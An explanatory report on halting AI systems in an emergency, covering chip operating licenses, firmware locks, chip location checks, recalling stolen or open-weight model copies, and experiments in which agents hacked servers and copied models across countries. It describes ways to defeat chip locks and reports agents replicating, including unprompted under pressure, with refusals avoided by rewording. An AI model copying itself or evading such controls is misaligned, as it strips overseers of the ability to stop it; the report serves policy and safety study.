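If a chip needed permission to work, a regulator could stop it by withholding that permission, even if the data center had backup generators. This would work even if the operator refused to cooperate or the regulator could not find the data center. Researchers have published several designs for such chips since 2024, but nobody is known to have built an AI chip that works this way.

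### How an operating license works

An operating license is a signed permission that expires. The issuing authority signs each license with a private key, and every chip contains the matching public key, which the chip uses to check the signature. The public key can't produce signatures, so someone who extracts it from a chip still can't forge a license.

In the design that Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes, a chip gets its permission in five steps:

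1. The chip powers on with an allowance of zero, so it can't do any useful work.
2. It generates a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a license for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The chip checks the signature and the nonce, then adds the permitted amount of computing to its allowance.
5. The allowance shrinks as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until a new license arrives.

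The nonce prevents the owner from reusing a license, because the chip requires a different number each time. Restarting the chip doesn't help the owner either, because that resets the allowance to zero.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides any such system into a license, a meter and a throttling action, which is what the chip does when its license runs out. The chip might slow down instead of stopping, which would disrupt a hospital that depends on it less, but a slow chip can still run an agent.

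A remote stop signal would be simpler than a license, but the chip's owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the signal. The chip might also be offline, in a shielded room at an unknown address. If the chip needs a regularly renewed license to run, blocking messages makes it stop sooner because renewals can't reach it. Neither a defiant owner nor an escaped agent that had taken over the server could forge the authority's signature on a renewal, though the agent might still get one by posing as an ordinary customer.

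A license also applies to a chip regardless of which model it is running. If investigators trace an agent to 5,000 chips, the authority can refuse to renew their licenses. If they can't trace it, the authority has to refuse renewal to everyone or demand evidence from each owner of what their chips are doing. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular model weights or approved workloads, which would allow a much narrower halt.

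### How quickly the chips would stop

Suppose that a license lasts T hours and that a chip asks for a new one only when the old one runs out. If the authority stops renewing licenses at some random moment, then:

average time until a chip stops = T ÷ 2

longest time until a chip stops = T

To stop every chip within six hours, licenses can last no more than six hours. Half the chips would then stop within three hours.

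An accidental failure of the licensing service would have the same effect. If it lasted an hour, a sixth of the chips would run out of permission, and if it lasted six hours, all of them would. Chips could protect themselves by renewing early. If a chip renews every R hours, and each new license replaces the old one, it always has between T − R and T hours left:

longest failure that stops no chips = T − R

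average time until a chip stops = T − (R ÷ 2)

| License lasts | Chip renews every | Average halt | Longest halt | Failure that every chip survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | None |
| 6 hours | 1 hour | 5½ hours | 6 hours | 5 hours |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | None |
| 3 days | 12 hours | 66 hours | 72 hours | 60 hours |

Six-hour licenses renewed hourly look like a reasonable compromise, but chips could run for as little as five hours after the licensing authority failed. The main part of AWS's October 2025 outage lasted more than 14 hours. A licensing outage that long would stop every chip with a six-hour or 12-hour license, including those running hospital software.

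Petrie assumes two licenses a day in one calculation, but recommends licenses that last for days where a network failure is a concern, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Licenses of that length are sensible for stolen chips, which would become useless within a week, but too slow for an emergency measured in hours. The authority could issue long licenses in normal times and short ones when it was worried, but it can't shorten a license it has already issued, so changing from three-day to six-hour licenses would take up to three days.

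Another difficulty is that the meter in Petrie's design counts operations rather than time, so an owner who expects to be refused a new allowance could make the current one last by running the chip slowly. At a tenth of full speed, a six-hour allowance lasts 60 hours. Running that slowly would ruin a training run, but an agent might still be usable. A chip that had to stop at a fixed time would need a clock that its owner could not tamper with. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes accurate timekeeping among its requirements for a related design.

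Synchronous training would be the easiest workload to interrupt, because one stopped chip holds up all the others. If a run uses 10,000 chips and their six-hour licenses expire at random times, the first expires after about:

6 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 10,001 ≈ 2 seconds

The developer's software could drop the stopped machines and restart from a checkpoint, but more chips would stop as the run continued. Copies of a finished model don't depend on one another this way, so some would keep running for the full six hours. That might be long enough for an agent to copy itself to chips that need no license.

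### From a firmware update to a sealed box

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module would stop the chip from working if its license or firmware (the low-level code that runs the hardware) was out of date. iPhones already use on-chip security to block unauthorized apps, and Google uses it to check remotely that chips in its data centers have not been compromised. Intel has sold licenses that unlock extra functions on its processors.

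These products usually don't have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to build versions that are secure enough. More than two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed on-chip metering among technologies that need research and have no working prototypes.

The quickest proposal would use chips that companies already own. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) outlines a firmware update that could reach both new and existing chips within a year. The update needs chips that can reject firmware Nvidia has not signed, refuse to go back to an older version, and store some data in memory that an attacker can't easily rewrite. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 already has all three features.

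Each license in this firmware design is a small file that names one chip and gives it a number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles. If the chip runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second, that lasts about a week:

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 590,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

If licenses were much shorter, the chip might run out of room to record them. It has to record which licenses it has used so that none can be reused, and the secure way to do this is to burn fuses that nobody can restore. Petrie guesses that a chip has tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. At one fuse per license and four licenses a day, 200 fuses would last 50 days. The chip could instead send the authority a nonce, a number used only once, for each license. This would use no fuses and make it harder for owners to save up licenses for use after the authority refuses to issue more, but the chip would have to contact the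 authority every time.

Firmware locks are also vulnerable to physical attack. An attacker can load altered firmware and disturb the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature, which sometimes makes the check pass. This is hard to do reliably on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that such locks will be imperfect but useful for reducing the number of smuggled chips that work. Disabling nine in ten smuggled chips would achieve that, but halting a spreading agent might require stopping more than nine in ten of its copies.

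Petrie's 2025 design would make the physical attack much harder by putting thousands of separate locks inside each chip. Every lock would control some small but essential task, such as sending data left or right, and would refuse to perform it without a valid license. An attacker would have to defeat most of the locks without damaging the tasks they control. The locks are small. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of them would add this much to an H100, which has 80 billion:

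10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 percent

Petrie mainly considers a secret project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Such a project could try to edit the circuits with a focused beam of ions, but the most common machines are too coarse for current AI chips. A government that helped to design or manufacture the chips would be harder to defend against, because it could weaken the locks before the chips were sold. Auditors could take sample chips apart to look for changes, but Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) find in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique gives enough protection.

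*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller processor. This "guarantee processor" would monitor all data entering or leaving the chip and could enforce detailed rules, such as requiring a license only for very large training runs. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the guarantee processor would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

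Sealed devices of this kind already protect cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four on sale with the highest rating under the US government's standard, and nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers did break an older IBM device. An enclosure for AI chips would have to let out far more heat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges a single enclosure easier to protect than thousands of exposed locks, but warns that it creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much the enclosure would slow the chip down. Operators might be able to add a version to existing servers by replacing their network cards.

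The sealed design could make a wide halt less disruptive. When a license expired, the chip could fall back on basic rules that still let small clusters or approved models run. A small clinic might then keep its AI tools while large training runs stopped. But an escaped agent needs few chips, so an exemption for small clusters could also cover it. Permanently approving a model is also risky, since people may discover its dangers only later.

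### How long until most chips had the switch?

A license can't stop a chip that was made without one, unless a firmware update adds it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If sales keep growing steadily at that rate and nobody retires old chips, the total computing power in use also doubles every nine months. The old chips' share therefore halves every nine months after a mandate takes effect:

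share of computing power with the switch after m months = 1 − 2^(−m/9)

| Time since the mandate took effect | Share with the switch |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 50% |
| 18 months | 75% |
| 27 months | 88% |
| 36 months | 94% |
| 60 months | 99% |

The formula optimistically assumes that every new chip, including those made in China, has a working switch from the first day. It also assumes that past sales grew at today's rate. Epoch says they grew faster in 2023, so the stock of old chips is smaller than the formula implies and the real share would rise somewhat faster. If growth slowed in future so that the total doubled every 18 months, the share would be 50 percent after 18 months instead of 75.

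Manufacturers also need time to design the chips before any mandate could take effect. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for this, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, based on older data from Epoch. The formula implies that about 92 to 97 percent of computing power would have the switch in the second stage. Even on the faster estimate, this would not happen until 2030 if companies start now.

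The percentages can also be misleading, because the amount of old computing power never shrinks in this calculation. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s when the mandate begins. Three years later, that computing power would be only 6 percent of the total, but it would still equal 20 million H100s. Half a percent of it would be enough for a 100,000-chip training cluster, and an escaped agent would need only a handful of chips. The switch would therefore become useful against the largest training runs, which need the newest chips, long before it became useful against agents.

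A firmware update could cover many of the old chips much sooner, but their owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips. That would probably work on large cloud companies, but an owner who expected to defy an order would have good reason to refuse.

### Who could be trusted with the keys?

Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, rejected the idea in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that Nvidia's GPUs had no kill switches and should not have them. Reber argued that kill switches would help hackers and hostile governments and damage trust in American technology. He compared installing one to letting a car dealer keep a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

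Nvidia also had sales to protect. Less than a week earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips and to claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door, but Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20. Since the suspicion of a remote switch was enough to put sales at risk, a real one could drive away more buyers.

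Reber's warning about hackers applies more to a stop button than to a license. A thief who stole the authority's private key could keep chips running after the authority had refused them, but could not use the key to turn anyone's chips off. To cause an outage, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key or block the licensing service. Petrie proposes storing backup copies of the key in several places, requiring several parties to sign each license, and using different keys for different batches of chips. These precautions protect well against theft and loss but less well against an attack on the licensing service, which would succeed sooner if licenses were shorter.

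In response to fears of back doors, CNAS argues that operating licenses don't require secret monitoring, so the design can be public. CNAS (2024) later cited Apple's Secure Enclave as an example of a hardware lock that protects customers' security and privacy. But Apple's customers benefit from the lock themselves because it deters thieves, whereas the owner of an AI chip would accept the risk of an outage mostly for other people's safety.

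To offset lost sales, Petrie and CNAS suggest relaxing export rules for chips with the switch, so that manufacturers could sell them to customers who can't buy advanced chips now. This might persuade a country with no other supplier to accept the switch. It is less likely to persuade China, which makes its own AI chips and would not want an American agency to be able to stop its data centers.

Petrie and colleagues admit that a worldwide system for controlling chips would have "significant potential for abuse". They propose dividing the power among several governments, which depends on an international agreement. If five governments all have to sign each license, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing, so a halt is fast but easy to abuse. Requiring only one signature protects owners, but it could make a halt impossible because all five governments would have to refuse.

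Abuse could also be hard to prove. A company could challenge an order under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act in court, but a licensing authority could stop the company's chips by not answering its renewal request, and then blame a backlog. A law could require the authority to renew every license on time unless it gave a written reason for refusing. The authority could also publish a record of its decisions, although Petrie and colleagues note that it is harder to prove that no license exists than that one does.

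### The Chip Security Act and location checks

The proposal closest to becoming US law would track chips but not shut them down. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to prevent chip smuggling to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July, the bill was likely to be added to the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Jim Banks's office.

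On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the act needed to be included, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress passes a defense bill every year, so the act now has a good chance of becoming law, but it was not yet law on December 4.

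*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House committee approved. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported AI chips have some "chip security mechanism" for checking whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Periodic visits by auditors would count as a mechanism, so the chips themselves might not change. Commerce would also have to require reports when a check fails or someone tampers with a chip. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years.

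Rehman would prefer random inspections to periodic ones, which smugglers could prepare for. The bill has larger gaps when it comes to an emergency halt. It contains no shutdown requirement, and because it applies to exports, it would not cover chips that American developers use in the United States.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who supports the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would go further by requiring a license to operate advanced GPUs. Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could build the tracking in the Chip Security Act. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) contrasts this with the public position of the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

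The usual way to check a chip's location is to send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a message within two milliseconds, it is within 200 kilometers of the computer that sent the message. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless a nearby device answers with the chip's stolen identity key. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is where it should be, while a slow one could mean smuggling or just a poor connection.

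On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to track GPU locations with its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software combines reports from the servers with the timing of messages and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small share of the millions of data center GPUs Nvidia sells each year. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no start date and that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best.

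A location check accurate to twenty miles can tell Singapore from Shanghai, but a circle that wide in northern Virginia contains a great many data centers. The check also doesn't show which model a chip is running. In an emergency, it would mainly help officials find chips they had already linked to an incident, especially if they kept a register of each chip's owner. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) says that Fleet Intelligence is not a remote shutdown system.

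Even tracking has opponents. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location checks would give attackers new ways into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the checks protect owners' privacy and would let American companies export more chips. The security risk depends partly on what happens when a chip fails a check. If the failure only triggers a report to the Commerce Department, an attacker who interferes with the check can cause false alarms but not an outage.

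That would change if lawmakers later required chips to lock themselves when they could not confirm their location. Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever ran the computers sending the timing messages could then disable a particular chip by ignoring it. A location lock would work much like an operating license and would need the same safeguards against outages and abuse.

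## What happens to copies and open weights?

Until chips have operating licenses, a halt has to reach every machine that runs a model. Models are easy to copy because their weights are ordinary files. A copy works as well as the original, and nothing in the file sends its location to the developer.

The time needed to copy the file depends on its size and the speed of the connection. For a model with a trillion weights (also called parameters) of one byte each:

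size = 10^12 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte = 8 × 10^12 bits

time at 10 gigabits per second = 8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds ≈ 13 minutes

time at 1 gigabit per second = 8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2 hours 13 minutes

Anthropic's API stopped serving Fable 5 in June 2026 after 4 hours and 38 minutes. In that time, the faster connection could transfer about 20 copies of a trillion-weight model, one after another. Recalling them would require finding all 20, because anyone with a remaining copy could make more.

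### What one copy needs to run

A copy on a disk does nothing until someone loads it into the memory of suitable chips. The smallest number of chips is roughly:

chips needed = (size of weights + working memory) ÷ memory per chip

Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them hold 1,128 gigabytes. That is enough for the trillion-weight model, with 128 gigabytes left for the text it is processing.

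Real models vary widely in size. 凤凰网's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026) gives the hardware needed to run two large Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues used a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-122B. The copying times below are based on the models' sizes.

| Model | Size of weights | Time to copy at 10 gigabits per second | Chips for one copy |
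|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | Under 2 minutes | 2 H100s |
| Mistral Large 4, compressed | 500 GB | 7 minutes | 4 B200s or B300s |
| GLM-5.2 | About 750 GB | 10 minutes | 8 H200s |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes | 8 high-memory chips |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 TB | 21 minutes | 16 H200s |

Published hardware requirements can overstate what an escaped agent would need to run a model. According to the cloud company GMI Cloud, the Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for its Kimi K3 model, but that setup is for serving many customers quickly. 凤凰网 prices 64 of the chips at 25.6 million yuan (roughly $3.6 million). *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) puts the hardware at about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million). A user posting on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page reported running K3 on one server with eight older AMD chips, and an escaped agent would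 need only that smaller setup.

The number of such servers can be estimated only roughly. Suppose that the world's AI chips are equivalent to 20 million H100s, as in the earlier licensing example, and that a chip with enough memory does the work of 2.5 H100s:

20 million ÷ 2.5 ÷ 8 chips per server = 1 million servers

Most of the machines would be busy with paid work in well-run data centers, but if even 1 percent were not, that would leave 10,000 to check. Checking them within hours would be a very large task.

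### Licensed and stolen copies

How far a halt reaches depends on how the copy came to be outside the developer's control.

| Kind of copy | Who could stop it | What a halt would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed for private deployment | The customer, or the operator of its building | Backups and modified versions that the customer has not recorded |
| Stolen | Police or a cloud provider, once they find it | Copies kept offline or in a country that protects the thief |
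| Made by an AI system | The owner of each machine it has reached | Machines whose owners have noticed nothing |
| Openly released | Each person or company running it | Anyone who refuses or never hears of the request |

Private deployments are the easiest to handle because the developer knows who its customers are. It can require them to keep a list of every copy, including backups, and to confirm in writing when the copies have been switched off. It could also encrypt the weights so that they load only with a key that it regularly renews. This would be a software version of an operating license, but a customer who controls the machine might be able to copy the decrypted weights from its memory. Some customers would also refuse. The Pentagon, for example, is unlikely to want a model on a classified network to depend on a key from the developer.

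If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may not know that a copy exists. Shutting down the developer's own service does not affect the stolen copy, and the thief could wait until the emergency was over before running it. If the thief rents chips, a cloud provider can end the rental once somebody identifies the account. If the thief is a government with its own data centers, no company or court in another country can switch the copy off.

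Preventing theft is therefore more useful than trying to recall stolen copies. A developer's servers mostly send out text, which takes up very little space, so a limit on outgoing data can slow a theft without disturbing customers. If only 10 gigabytes a day can leave unnoticed, stealing a terabyte takes 100 days instead of 13 minutes, which gives the company's security staff months to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a disk.

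### The strongest open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up control of the copies. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among large open-weight models in late 2026, followed by Tencent's Hy4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro through its own API on October 23 and published the weights on Hugging Face in early November. Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model before it published the weights.

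Kimi K3.1 Pro performed nearly as well as the best closed models when it came out. Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Willison had not previously seen an open-weight or soon-to-be-open model score so well against the frontier.

Other measurements put open models several months behind:

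- On general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.
- On hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.
- A later test of GLM-5.3, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put the hacking lag at six to seven months.
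- *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

The difference between public and private tests suggests that developers may be tuning open models to questions they can see. If so, the true lag is longer than the public scores imply, though still short. Halting a closed model may end the problem if that model is misbehaving. But if a government halts it because of what any model that capable could do, the halt has probably gained less than a year before an open model can do the same.

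### What removing an open model achieves

Users mainly get an open-weight model by downloading it from a site such as Hugging Face or its Chinese counterpart ModelScope, or by paying a company to run it for them. Artificial Analysis lists 18 hosted versions of K3.1 Pro and 29 of GLM-5.3, some of them from the same company. For Hy4, it lists only Tencent's own version.

Asking the hosting companies to stop would probably have the larger immediate effect. K3 is free to download but expensive to run, so 快刀青衣 advises individuals and small businesses to pay for access instead. If most users follow that advice, a few dozen companies could end most of the model's ordinary use within hours by cutting off access, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This would not stop people who run the model privately, which criminals have good reason to do.

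Removing the files from download sites works more slowly. It makes the model harder to find for people who do not have it yet. It also interrupts some existing users, because the standard software fetches a model from Hugging Face by name, so a new server with no saved copy would fail to start. Servers already running the model would continue to run it.

The files may also still be on the same site under another name. Hugging Face's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* records one user copying an earlier Kimi model into a separate collection. A site can find exact duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, but further training changes the weights and so the fingerprint. Download counts are a poor guide to how many copies remain, since one company may download a model once and load it onto a thousand servers, while an automated test may download it every night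 and delete it.

Lawmakers mostly accept that nobody can recall copied or open-weight models. SB 1047's shutdown duty excluded copies outside the developer's control. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu said that the federal bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models, though they might later become part of an alert system. He called them a difficult problem because people can change a model however they like once it is on the internet.

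### Why publish a model that nobody can recall?

For many users, the lack of an off switch is an advantage. According to AISI, open weights let customers keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and rely on a version that no supplier can alter or retire. Open weights also help safety researchers, since some of their experiments, including some of AISI's own, need direct access to the weights.

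Open models also help defenders, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face in July. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

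Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A developer that keeps its weights private could add a filter or ban the accounts responsible once it learned of such attacks. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently gives up both options, and that anyone with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

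The remaining safeguard is to leave the dangerous ability out before release. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro by cutting hacking material from the training data, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found Moonshot's account of measuring and reducing the model's ability to write exploits unusually frank for a product launch. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, there is early evidence that removing harmful data can work without damaging useful abilities, but it is unclear how well this works in practice. A buyer with enough data and chips could also try to train the ability back in.

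The strongest reason for publishing weights is that most models will never cause an emergency, while their users benefit every day. That argument weakens as models become more capable, because an irreversible mistake becomes more harmful. A delay between opening the API and publishing the weights, like Moonshot's two weeks, is an easy precaution. A longer delay would give outside testers more time to find problems while the developer could still withdraw the model.

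### Can AI systems copy themselves?

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights and the software needed to run them. An agent built on a closed model could more easily copy only its instructions and tools and have each copy call the same model through the API. Such copies could do a lot of damage, but they would all stop working when the developer withdrew the model.

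AISI's *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests, divided self-replication into four abilities: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running out of human reach. On 15 of the 20 kinds of task, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On the hardest versions, it had that chance on nine of the 20. The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They struggled to get past realistic defenses around the weights and to set up copies that would last, and they never passed the tests' identity check.

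According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the success rate on 11 of the 20 kinds of task rose from below 5 percent for the best model of early 2023 to above 60 percent for two models by the summer of 2025. AISI still thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing.

RepliBench tested those steps separately. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested several of them together. They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a working model there and check that it answered. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused.

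| Model | Released | Runs ending in a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open weights | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open weights | 33% |

Only the Qwen models were copying themselves, because the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate to 15 percent. But refusals were inconsistent, and describing the task differently could often avoid them.

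In one run, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy setting up the next. No human helped after the first instruction. Making all three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and a developer could take that long to decide whether to act.

The experiment was easier than real life because each server had one simple flaw and no defenses, the agents knew which server to attack, and every server had suitable chips. Two months later, newer agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, so the weak defenses are now less of a reason to doubt the experiment's result. The other two conditions still matter, because an escaped agent would have to find machines that were both vulnerable and able to run it.

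None of this shows that models want to escape. Air and colleagues instructed their agents to replicate, and they report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. But some situations can produce attempts. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave agents control of a computing cluster and ordinary duties such as balancing its load. According to Air and colleagues' summary, more than half the models tried to replicate under pressure. Adding copies of a program is a normal way to balance load. The attempts may therefore reflect overzealous work more than a wish to survive, though the reason would make little difference to anyone who had to find the copies.

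Company policies, by contrast, now give autonomous replication less weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

### What limits a loose copy

A shortage of suitable machines is probably the main obstacle. Air and colleagues think the hardest step outside the laboratory would be finding servers with large enough chips that an agent could reach and break into, since few machines on the open internet qualify. Smaller models ease this shortage because they can run on more machines. Qwen3.6-27B needs a single A100, a chip from 2020, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched frontier models from a year earlier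 or less.

An agent that rents servers doesn't need to break into them, but it has to pay. Air and colleagues put the price of renting an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $700 to $1,400 a month. The user who ran Kimi K3 on AMD chips estimated that renting that server would cost $6,000 a month, and one with eight B300s $25,000. A thousand copies of K3 would therefore cost at least $6 million a month. An agent could steal or earn the money, but each payment creates a record, and every model failed the identity checks in AISI's 2025 tests. AISI expected better image generators to make those checks less effective.

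Electricity limits a large population of copies much more than a single one. 快刀青衣 puts the power use of 64 chips at almost 45 kilowatts, so eight of them would use:

45 ÷ 64 × 8 ≈ 5.6 kilowatts

That is less power than many home car chargers use. Newer chips need more and cooling adds to the total, but no utility would notice the load.

Every copy also needs upkeep. Servers fail, passwords expire, owners reinstall their software and cloud companies close unpaid accounts. Keeping a copy running was among the models' weakest skills in both rounds of AISI's 2025 tests. A copy on stolen machines slows down the owner's work, which gives someone a reason to investigate.

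A copy can be detected because making it requires transferring a very large file, and running it keeps expensive chips busy. AI companies do both all day, so this activity is easiest to notice where it is unusual, such as on a university's server over a holiday. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organizations to detect an intruder, while each new copy in their experiment took 30 to 60 minutes.

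A simple model shows how much the success rate matters. If every copy tries to make another once an hour and succeeds with probability p, then on average:

copies after n hours = (1 + p)^n

With a success rate of one in three, a single copy becomes about 1,000 in a day, and with 6 percent, it becomes four. To keep the number from growing, responders would have to remove 25 percent of the copies every hour in the first case and about 6 percent in the second. The formula assumes an endless supply of vulnerable machines. If the agent could reach only 50, it would stop at 50 copies, and patching the machines it had not yet reached would help as much as finding the copies.

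## Could a halt reach the whole world?

A model can be copied to another country in minutes, but a government's order to stop it usually has no force abroad. A worldwide halt would require either that governments had agreed beforehand to stop the AI chips on their own territory, or that one government was prepared to act against machines everywhere. How much either approach would have to do depends on where the chips are.

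### Where the chips are

Most AI computing power is in the United States, which has received 72 percent of what has been added since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China has received about 10 percent, including chips it makes itself, and all other countries share the remaining 18 percent or so. The United States and its allies therefore have between 72 and 90 percent, depending on how much of that remainder is in allied countries. Europe probably adds little, since Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes it will have only about 5 percent in 2031.

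Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, meaning as much computing power as that many Nvidia H100 chips. Combining the two sources gives a rough idea of what a halt would miss:

| Who halts the chips on their territory | Share stopped | H100-equivalents still running |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 72% | 4.8 million |
| The United States and China | 82% | 3.1 million |
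| Every country except China | 90% | 1.7 million |

The estimates of how many chips would still be running are probably too low, because the total leaves out most of the chips sold in 2026. Even 1.7 million H100s would be enough for 17 training clusters of 100,000 chips, though the chips may not be in groups that large. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

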